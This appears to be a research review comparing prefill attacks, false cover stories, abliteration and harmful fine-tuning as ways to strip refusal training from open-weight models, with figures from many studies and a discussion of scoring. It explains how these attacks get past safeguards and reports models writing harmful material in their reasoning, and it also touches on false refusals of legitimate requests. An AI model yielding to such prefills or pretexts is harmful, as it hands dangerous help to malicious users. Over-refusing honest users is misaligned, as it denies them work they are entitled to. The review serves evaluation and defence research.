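# Removing refusals from open-weight models: prefill attacks, false cover stories and weight editing compared

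## Open weights, refusal training and how attacks are scored

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Before publishing one, a developer usually trains it to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. People who have the parameters can get around that training in several ways, three of which need no further training: the prefill attack, the false cover story and abliteration. These methods differ in how often they work, what they require and how good the resulting answers are.

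The parameters, also called weights, are numbers, nearly 120 billion of them in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Together they determine how the model turns a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Anyone with the file of weights and a large enough computer can do this in private. The available models are strong. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time, 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

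### How refusal training works

Most of the information in a model's weights comes from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts them to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes afterwards. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply.

Other methods use comparisons between answers. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank answers and the developer trains a second model to predict the rankings. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without this second model. For a harmful request, the preferred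 answer is the refusal.

A developer also has to stop the model from refusing too much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report on its open-weight family, describes adversarial and borderline test prompts. Meta's team used the adversarial prompts to measure how often the model broke the rules, and the borderline ones to measure what the report calls false refusal, where the model declined even though a safe and helpful answer was possible. Training therefore has to separate borderline requests the model should answer from those it should refuse, and a request's wording and stated purpose help determine which group it belongs to.

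Refusal training leaves the knowledge from pretraining largely in place. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) start from the premise that if the harmful knowledge is already in the weights, an attacker only needs to stop the model from refusing.

### What a hosted provider controls

When a company runs a closed model on its own machines, refusal is one of several layers of protection. An input filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can block the answer before it reaches the user. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering as the most widely used defence in production. The company can also check who its customers are, log what they ask, close the accounts of those who misuse the service, and patch the model when someone finds a weakness.

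A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

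Somebody who downloads a model faces none of these controls. A developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but the downloader decides whether to run them. Taking the files down slows their spread, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), but existing copies keep circulating. The remaining protection is whatever the developer trained into the weights, which for harmful requests is mostly refusal training. Refusal training can fail even without a deliberate attack. In 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts.

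According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

### The three methods and harmful fine-tuning

A model normally generates the first words of its answer, and any refusal tends to come there. In a prefill attack, as defined in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), the attacker fixes those words in advance and the model continues from them. Every later token then depends on both the request and an opening that already implies consent.

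In a false cover story attack, the attacker adds an untrue reason or setting to the request to make it look legitimate, without changing the weights or the start of the answer. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model text, so people can also try this on hosted models.

Abliteration changes the model's weights. The attacker compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, looks for the refusal direction (a pattern in that activity that largely governs whether the model refuses), and edits the weights to cancel it. The edit requires no training and is saved in an ordinary model file, which the attacker can use or share.

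Harmful fine-tuning is the older alternative, and the one most designers of safeguards have had in mind. The attacker trains the model further on examples that undo refusal or add harmful skill, and adding skill is much harder. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They let it browse the web during biology training and used hacking challenges to train it in cybersecurity. Prefilling, cover stories and abliteration teach the model nothing new, so they can only bring out what it learned in earlier training.

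### Attack success rate and its judges

Researchers score all these attacks in much the same way. They take a list of harmful requests, run the attack on each, pass the answers to a judge and report the attack success rate, the share of requests that the judge counts as answered. For n requests with answers r₁ to rₙ, and a judge J that returns 1 for harmful compliance and 0 for anything else, the rate is

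ASR = (J(r₁) + J(r₂) + … + J(rₙ)) / n.

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the figure is the share of an attacker's goals that are achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed. A goal may have been attempted once or several hundred times.

The judge can be a person, a word list or a model. A word list counts any answer without stock refusal phrases as a success, which takes little compute but also counts nonsense as a success. Some model judges are general-purpose models with written scoring instructions, and others are smaller models trained only for this job, like the classifier that Mazeika and colleagues released with HarmBench. Many judges return only yes or no. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed the judge in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to measure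 how much an answer would help the person asking. It gives a refusal 0, and otherwise averages two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing it is. Struppek and colleagues use two model judges and count a success only when both score the answer at 0.8 or higher.

The choice of scoring method affects the result. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), two judges labelled the same non-refusing answers from edited models, and one labelled 75.1% of them harmful, the other 55.8%. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with word lists, changing the number of tokens the model generates before scoring could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

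### The main test sets

Most of the figures in this field come from a few datasets. AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, is one of the oldest. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it and counted an attack as successful if the model made any reasonable attempt to comply. The list is repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. BeaverTails was originally training material. It contains 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, which crowdworkers labelled across 14 categories of harm. Later researchers, including Kuo and colleagues, used it for testing.

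HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject areas, 400 of them in text alone and 110 with an image. A hundred of the text items come with background that makes the request too specific for a search engine to answer. StrongREJECT, the test set that goes with Souly and colleagues' judge, has 313 questions in six categories. A person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour. This makes a model's answers easy to check, but it also means the set contains no rare or closely held knowledge.

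*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the narrowest set, with 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The team built it because many requests in the older sets are dual-use. An innocent person might want much the same information, and a slight rewording turns a request the model should refuse into one it should answer. Attacks that work by rewording therefore look stronger on those sets than they are. The ClearHarm requests are single-use, meaning that no framing would make a full answer acceptable. In the team's internal tests, many attacks with high scores elsewhere did noticeably worse on them.

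Rates on AdvBench and ClearHarm thus measure different things. A more basic fault is that some sets include prompts that are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from one large comparison of attacks and found that many broke no provider's rules. In the political activity category, only one in ten was a clear violation. The tested models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts with no attack.

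The prompt sets are also small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from the wider testing literature that small evaluations give wide margins of error and unreliable comparisons. On ClearHarm's 179 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 57%, so a gap of five points between two attacks could easily be chance. Because most of these sets are public, developers may have trained newer models on them, which would raise refusal rates on the test without making the refusals any harder to remove.

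### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker with a downloaded model can try as often as the electricity bill allows. Many studies reflect this with best-of-N scoring, which counts a request as answered if any one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When an attack counts as successful if any attempt works, its reported success rate rises with the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a 20% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, over five attempts, and a 3% chance becomes 1 − 0.97¹¹⁵, or about 97%, over 115. Struppek and colleagues made 115 attempts, using 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each. They also gave the model 115 chances with no prefill, so their before-and-after comparison is fair, but comparing their figure with another team's single-attempt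 rate would not be.

Researchers have made that mistake in print. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, when its own attack had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. They also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more cautious models of its day, 50 times each with no attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had scored 88%, under a different judge.

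The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, whereas real requests differ enormously. Suppose one request in five always works and the other four never do. The single-attempt rate is 20%, and five attempts still yield 20%, not the 67% calculated from the formula. If the chances vary more smoothly, with most requests near zero and a few near certainty, five attempts might raise the rate from 20% to about 41%.

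Measured success rates tend towards the extremes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a group of requests that succeed on nearly every try and a long tail that rarely do, with a large share never succeeding in 100 tries. Attempts can also succeed or fail together because they share a cause. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that when prompts that had worked once were resent with less randomness in the model's choice of words, each tended either to work every time or to fail every time. Trying different variants reduces this effect, since one variant may work on a request where another always fails.

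Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of their weight edit on BeaverTails questions, against a model with an added safeguard. A single randomly chosen version succeeded 4% of the time. If the versions had succeeded independently of each other, at least one would have succeeded about 98% of the time, but the actual figure was 73%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, address the problem by estimating how an attack's chance of success varies across requests, instead of using one average. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within 2 percentage points on average, while a simpler extrapolation was off by 12. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against one hosted model, an attack that trailed another at one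 attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Best-of-N scoring also assumes that the attacker can tell which of the N answers is the good one. An attacker needs no expertise to spot an answer that is not a refusal, but may not know enough to pick out the one correct answer among 115 on a technical subject.

### Kinds of cost

Success rates don't measure how much work an attack takes, and the three methods differ in when that work is done. Abliteration takes work once per model, and afterwards the edited model needs only the usual computation to answer a request. The same is true of harmful fine-tuning. One person can edit a model and thousands can download the result. Prefills and cover stories need little or no preparation of the model, but they add work to each request. Repeated attempts multiply that work, since 115 attempts mean 115 answers to generate and sort through.

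Either sort of effort can consist of computing, skill or the attacker's time, and an attack that needs little of one may need a lot of another. AISI reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current defences against fine-tuning, which takes little computing but still requires somebody who can run a training job. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training systems, which few attackers could match, to try to make gpt-oss more skilled. An attack can also use work already done with another method. Struppek and colleagues had an already abliterated model write most of their prefills, so part of the work behind those prefills was somebody else's earlier weight edit.

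Attacks can also cause capability loss, a drop in the model's ordinary performance. Souly and colleagues found that attacks which get past refusal tend to make the model worse at the task itself, which matters most to an attacker who wants difficult technical help. Researchers usually measure the loss by giving the model standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and science with and without the attack. Safeguards can cause capability loss too. The ones that Kuo and colleagues examined generally left models worse at following harmless instructions.

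## Experiments with prefill attacks

Prefill attacks work because refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing two chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B, with their base models, the versions before refusal training. The requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

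### Refusal in the first few tokens

The Llama chat model began its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then fixed phrases like these as the opening words of the base models' answers, which is the reverse of a prefill attack. Without a fixed opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With a refusal phrase in place, the rates fell to between 2% and 16% for Llama and between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. These base models had not been trained to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary text that a reply that opens this way seldom goes on to grant the request.

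Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few refusal phrases more likely at the start. To find out whether it had done so here, the team took a set of harmful answers and, at each token, compared the chat model's probabilities for the next token with the base model's. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P_chat(v) × log(P_chat(v) / P_base(v)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. For both Llama and Gemma it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no refusal training at all.

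A small calculation shows why this matters. The probability that a model answers request x with a particular harmful text h, made up of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

One small factor makes the whole product small. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves all the others at 1. Such a model never produces the harmful answer by itself, but always does if someone supplies the first token.

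As a less extreme example with invented numbers, suppose a model opens with agreement 1% of the time and, when it does, completes the harmful answer 90% of the time. An ordinary request then succeeds on 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%, of attempts. A prefill supplies the agreement, so the attack succeeds 90% of the time. If training had also cut the completion rate from 90% to 5%, the prefill would succeed only 5% of the time. A tester who sent each model a hundred ordinary requests would probably see at most a couple of harmful answers from either, and might well pass both.

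The same numbers partly explain why plain repetition works. The model occasionally produces an agreeable opening on its own, and a 0.9% chance per attempt becomes about a 65% chance of at least one success over 115 independent attempts.

The effect on a real model was large, though smaller than in the invented case. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. Five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42%, ten to 52%, and forty to 57%, so most of the increase came from the first five. Harmful fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the earliest tokens again changed most.

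### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues blame the training data for models' vulnerability to prefill attacks. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only answers that the model itself produces, and once nearly all its answers to harmful requests begin with a refusal, the model rarely practices recovering from a harmful opening.

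*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives another reason, which applies even when the training examples contain long refusals. Once a refusal has begun, the rest follows naturally, so the model learns little from the later tokens and its behaviour at those positions stays largely unchanged. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights), which are concentrated on the early tokens. It describes this pattern as an inevitable result of training a model to predict one token at a time.

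Calling the success of prefill attacks "inevitable" is too strong if the claim covers all possible training data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal at a random point within the first 100 tokens. Afterward, five-token prefills succeeded 3% of the time and forty-token prefills 4.5%, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The test prefills were the beginnings of harmful answers, much like those in the extra training, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of prefill. Harmful fine-tuning still worked on the retrained model.

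Other kinds of training can also affect later parts of the answer. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 almost three times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation, on average across three models, and it improved resistance to prefilling. Protecting only the opening would not be enough, since *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* describes attacks that interfere later in the answer.

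### What a prefill does inside the model

A prefilled model may still represent the request as harmful. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked two signals in the internal activity of several open-weight models as they processed a prefill. One signal was associated with words of refusal, the other with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level and remained detectable as the model continued writing. The refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

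*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a compatible result. When the marker that normally opens the model's turn was inserted partway through an answer, the model's recognition of harm was much easier to read at that marker than in the surrounding text, and it became clearer the later the marker appeared.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the fading refusal signal causes the failure or only accompanies it. They built a defence that pushes the signal back up during the prefill and afterwards. Against a short fixed prefill, it cut the attack's success rate on the StrongREJECT questions from 65–83% to under 4% on all four models tested. Pushing the activity in random directions instead left success at 35–50% on three of the models, which suggests that the defence worked by restoring the refusal signal specifically. On the fourth, Gemma 4 E4B, random pushes worked almost as well, so that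 result doesn't show whether the fading signal causes the failure. The defence runs alongside the model, so a downloader could leave it out, as with a published filter.

### The first tests

Researchers showed that prefilling worked before they had a good explanation for it. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that earlier work on attacks had assumed an attacker could write only the user's side of the conversation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also write the start of the model's reply. The researchers used a base model with no refusal training to write these openings, which took about a second each, while attacks that search for an effective string of characters could take an hour or two per request.

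On 485 AdvBench prompts, an automatic judge found that their attack succeeded 66% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 51% on Llama 2 13B. Without the attack, it had found no harmful answers from either model. On two sizes of Vicuna, another open chat model, the attack succeeded about 86% of the time. One of the researchers also read the Llama 2 7B answers and put the success rate at 91%. The judge had missed about a third of the answers that the human reader considered harmful, apparently because of stock apologies in the text. The human reader counted an answer as harmful even if the model later backtracked, reasoning that an attacker would already have what they wanted.

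### The FAR.AI study

For the next two years, most studies of prefilling covered a handful of models and one or two kinds of opening. Struppek and colleagues, at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, published a much larger test in February 2026. They tried 23 prefill strategies, most of them new, on 50 models from six providers. None imitated a particular model's usual responses. Their main test set was the 179 ClearHarm requests.

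An answer had to pass both automatic judges. One rated it from 0 to 5 on how much it would help somebody do harm, with 4 as the pass mark, and the other returned only yes or no. Neither judge was given the prefill, so an incriminating opening written by the attacker could not count as the model's own work.

The study reports two success rates for each model. The first is the rate for the strategy that did best on that model, where a strategy succeeds on a request if any of its five variants works. The second counts a request as answered if any of the 115 prefills across all strategies works. Choosing the best strategy can raise the first rate by chance, so the team gave the no-prefill baseline the same advantage by dividing its 115 answers per request into 23 groups of five and treating each group as a strategy.

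Struppek and colleagues look most closely at six large, recent models. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and gpt-oss-120b. (The gpt-oss-120b figure comes from a set-up adapted to that model's answer format.) The rate was much lower for Qwen3-Next Thinking, at about 32%. With every strategy allowed, the success rate was close to 100% for all the models except Qwen3-Next Thinking, where it was 75%.

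Prefilling made a much bigger difference for some models than for others. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably without a prefill, so nearly all of the success against them was due to the attack. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts without a prefill. An attacker could therefore get harmful answers to most requests by repeating them, and prefilling mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models in the study were also vulnerable to repeated requests without a prefill.

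Success rates varied widely between strategies. A generic expression of agreement, which is how people usually describe the attack, averaged 19.6% across the six models, while the most successful strategy averaged 73.7%. Some strategies worked well on one model and poorly on another. A developer who tested only generic agreement before a release could wrongly conclude that a model was fairly safe.

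### Model size

Struppek and colleagues found that larger models were generally no safer. Across different sizes of Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, the attack success rate with all strategies allowed stayed about the same. In one family of Qwen reasoning models, it rose with size.

This comparison would miss a modest benefit of size, though, because the 115 prefills succeed on nearly every request to both small and large models. Tests with one attempt hint at such a benefit. Llama 2 13B resisted the attack by Vega and colleagues better than Llama 2 7B did, and the single generic prefill that Kuo and colleagues tried had less effect on an 8B Llama model than on 1B and 3B versions. Size may give some protection against a single mediocre prefill, but it gave little against an attacker who could try many.

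### Reasoning models

Several of the models in the study are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning about a request before giving a final answer. An attacker can therefore put a prefill in either the reasoning or the final answer. The reasoning could also give the model a chance to reconsider before it answers. In their main experiments, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning.

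Successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 reasoning models usually produced the harmful material in the reasoning. The models often refused in the final answer, but by then they had already written what the attacker wanted.

gpt-oss-120b behaved differently. When the team targeted its reasoning stage, only 25% of requests succeeded even with all the strategies allowed, and the model mostly gave a short explanation of why the request broke the rules and then refused. Together with Qwen3-Next Thinking's 32% for the best single strategy, this is the best evidence in the study that training can make a model harder to prefill. It was far from complete protection, as attacks tailored to each model overcame much of the resistance, and the researchers say they needed little effort to devise the one for gpt-oss-120b.

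### How much weight the figures can bear

Counting harmful reasoning as a successful attack affects the results for four of the six main models. It is the right choice for open-weight models, because the person running the model can read everything it writes. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the user might see only a refusal from the same response. Studies that judge only the final answer will report lower rates for the same behaviour, so their figures are not comparable with these.

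Errors by the automatic judges matter more when every strategy is allowed. If a judge wrongly counted one harmless answer in a hundred as a success, 115 independent attempts would produce at least one false success on 69% of requests. The design limits this problem by requiring both judges to be wrong about the same answer, and by using runs without prefills as a baseline with just as many chances for error. The baseline is an imperfect check, because a half-compliant answer to a strange prefill is probably harder to judge than a plain refusal. Struppek and colleagues read some of the answers and found a few errors in both directions, which they considered too few to change the overall pattern.

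The requests were also simple, and most asked for general information that took little reasoning to provide. The study did not include highly technical requests, such as how to convert one specific compound into another. The researchers expect prefilling to work on those too, but did not test it. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and Vega and colleagues had already noticed that some successful attacks produced only vague or mistaken answers. The rates are therefore good evidence about whether models refuse, but weaker evidence about how much help an attacker would get.

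### Later tests

Later experiments found the same weakness in newer models. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B with one fixed prefill and one attempt per request. The success rate was 0% to 10% without the prefill and 54% to 89% with it, depending on the model and the test set. With prefills of 500 tokens, it reached 83% to 94%. These are small models, and the team switched off Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning, so the results don't show how well the attack works on large reasoning models.

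Yang and colleagues found that prefilling raised success against Llama 3.1 8B from 6% to 65% on a sample of AdvBench prompts. Kuo and colleagues, using the same model and judge, found that a single generic prefill raised success on AdvBench only from 5% to 10%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, but the choice of prefill is the most likely explanation, because success rates varied widely between prefill strategies in the FAR.AI study. A low score for one prefill is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will resist others.

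Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested three models through their developers' online interfaces, using 100 AdvBench prompts under six conditions, for a total of 1,800 cases. With no attack, at most 1% of prompts succeeded on any model. Prefilling only the answer worked on 78% or 83% of prompts for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 19% or 56% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, depending on the prefill, and on 1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Fabricated reasoning without a prefilled answer almost never worked on any of the models.

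DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only open-weight model of the three, sometimes began a harmful answer and then broke off. Under one of the prefills, it did this in 22% of cases, slightly more often than it complied fully. Qi and colleagues had tried to train this kind of recovery into Llama 2. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge in this study, which is a drawback, although its ratings matched those of one of the researchers on 92 of 100 rescored answers.

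Claude Haiku 4.5 is the strongest evidence that developers can make models more resistant to prefill attacks. Anthropic says it tests for susceptibility to prefills, and Brůna and colleagues suggest that recent Claude models may be getting better at detecting text they did not write. But they ran their experiment through a hosted service whose safety measures users can't turn off, so they can't tell how much of the resistance is in the weights and would remain if someone could download them.

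### Hosted services that have dropped prefilling

A simpler remedy for hosted providers is to stop accepting prefills. Anthropic once let customers steer Claude's answers by prefilling them. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's notice from April, Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support this. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that prefilling Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1 returns an error, as it did on Fable 5.

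Brůna and colleagues found that OpenAI's interfaces ignored any prefill the user supplied. Google had removed prefilling from the main interface for Gemini 3 but still accepted it through a second one kept for compatibility with other software. The Gemini attacks used this second interface. The researchers reported the problem to the affected providers in May 2026.

None of this protects a downloaded model. Even if DeepSeek removed prefilling from its own service, every downloaded copy of V4 Flash would still accept prefills.

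## Experiments with false cover stories

A hosted service can stop accepting prefills, but users can still give reasons for their requests. A false cover story works because the reason it gives would often justify helping if it were true.

### Why a stated reason can change the answer

Developers train a model both to help people with legitimate needs and to refuse people who mean harm. These aims conflict when both groups want the same information. A locksmith and a burglar may both ask how a certain lock fails, and the model can only tell them apart by what they write. If requests that gave a professional reason usually got a helpful answer in training, giving such a reason makes an answer more likely, even if the reason is false.

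Suppose 1,000 people ask a sensitive question and say it is for research, and 5 of them are lying. Refusing everyone stops the 5 liars and turns away 995 honest users. If a share q of the askers are lying, answering a liar does harm H, and answering an honest user brings benefit B, then refusing everyone is the better policy when

qH > (1 − q)B.

If 5 in 1,000 users are lying, refusing them all is better than answering them all only when the harm from one liar is more than 199 times the benefit to one honest user. A question about a common lock is probably below that threshold, and a question about starting a pandemic is far above it. Detecting some of the liars is of limited help, because a model that flagged 80% of them and 10% of the honest users would refuse 4 liars and about 100 honest users.

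*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy for biology that sorts requests into three groups. A model should refuse requests for knowledge that could help cause a catastrophe, and it should always answer benign questions. The third group is dual-use research, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone do harm. The model should answer these requests from verified researchers and refuse them from the general public. A company can check a researcher's credentials before it opens an account, but anyone who downloads a model can claim to be a researcher, so the policy for dual-use requests can't work for downloaded models.

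### Early work on persuasion

People who use cover stories may claim a profession or institutional backing, or set the request inside a fictional story. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2025 classification of such attacks, also lists urgency and emotional appeals among the forms of persuasion that people try on models. Some persuasion involves no lie, as when a user flatters the model or argues with it.

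*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic study. The researchers listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, only a few of which, such as misrepresentation, are outright deception. They then trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite plain harmful requests using a chosen technique. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

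Within ten trials per request, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on the open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat and on the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the trials were independent, a 92% rate over ten would correspond to about 22% for one. Repetition may also explain some of the success on Llama, since Chouldechova and colleagues got harmful answers from the same model by repetition alone. All three models date from 2023, so the result mainly shows that persuasion could work about equally well with and without access to the weights.

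### Changing only the stated purpose

A more recent test kept the technical content of each request the same and varied the stated purpose. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, reported the results of this pilot in a July 2026 press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. Its testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with a single attempt at each prompt. The requests gave an openly harmful purpose, no particular purpose, or a benign one such as research. Changing the purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

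A real attacker would seldom announce a plan to kill people, so it would be more useful to compare giving a false reason with giving none. The press release doesn't report that comparison. Part of the 25-point gap may come from models refusing users who admit to bad intentions, as developers want them to.

The 17% and 42% figures also combine open and closed models. Two of the 27 were open-weight models with their refusals already removed, and they complied with nearly every request. If every model contributed equally and those two complied at the same rate whatever the stated purpose, compliance among the other 25 rose from about 11% to about 38%. The published figures therefore probably understate somewhat how much the stated purpose affects an ordinary model.

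The pilot was small for the number of models it covered. Each model gave about 90 answers, or roughly 30 per purpose if the testers divided them evenly. A rate of 42% on 30 answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 60%, which is too wide to tell which models are most affected by a research reason. The tests were in English only and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list. The organisation paid for the work itself and campaigns for developers and governments to act on this problem, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

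In 15% of all answers, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. A word-list judge would probably have counted these answers as safe.

Withdrawing a research reason can raise refusal rates. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports on requests to build experiments that raised welfare concerns, and counts a response as a refusal if the model declined or left out the harmful core. When the user said that the experiment was not for research, the refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51% for Claude, which is closed, and from 13–18% to 55% for Kimi, an open-weight family. The similar increases suggest that sensitivity to stated purpose comes from how developers generally train models rather than from anything specific to open release. The researchers didn't test whether further justification would overcome the refusals.

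Giving a legitimate reason can also make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studies how models treat people who defend computer networks, gives an example in which Llama-3.3-70B refused a request that mentioned training for a security competition but answered a version that played down the training and competition. Other words changed too, so this example doesn't prove that the stated purpose caused the refusal. It does suggest that security vocabulary can count against an honest user, even when it is part of an explanation of why the request is legitimate.

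### What role-play changes inside a model

A cover story might stop a model from detecting that a request is harmful, or the model might detect the harm and answer anyway. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested these two possibilities with role-play, in which the attacker gives the model a character and a scene. For each harmful request that models refused when asked plainly, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, then placed both inside the same role-play text.

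The researchers recorded the models' internal activity over the words of the request and again over the marker tokens just before the answer. At each place, they subtracted the average activity for the harmless twins from the average for the harmful ones. If r is this difference without role-play and δ is the difference with it, then

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

measures how much of the original difference remains. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains in that direction. As an invented example, a score of 0.9 over the request and 0.3 just before the answer would mean that the model still distinguishes the harmful request from its twin, but that much less of the distinction reaches the point where the answer begins.

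Chowdhury and colleagues found this pattern in three model families. Where they could compare the two outcomes, the score just before the answer was lower when role-play had overturned the refusal than when the refusal survived. When they restored the missing difference at that point, refusals returned, which is evidence that its loss helps cause the failure. Yang and colleagues saw much the same thing with prefills.

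The team also divided each role-play text into a character, a scene and a set of closing instructions, and tried all eight ways of including or omitting them. An element that had little effect alone could have a large one when combined with others. A developer who tests each kind of pretext separately could therefore underestimate the effect of a combination.

### Requests that hide their purpose

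An attacker can also hide the hazard while giving no reason for the request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks that look like normal laboratory work but contain a danger that becomes clear only on analysing an attached file. It also has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, many of which use alarming words for legitimate purposes. Human experts wrote both sets.

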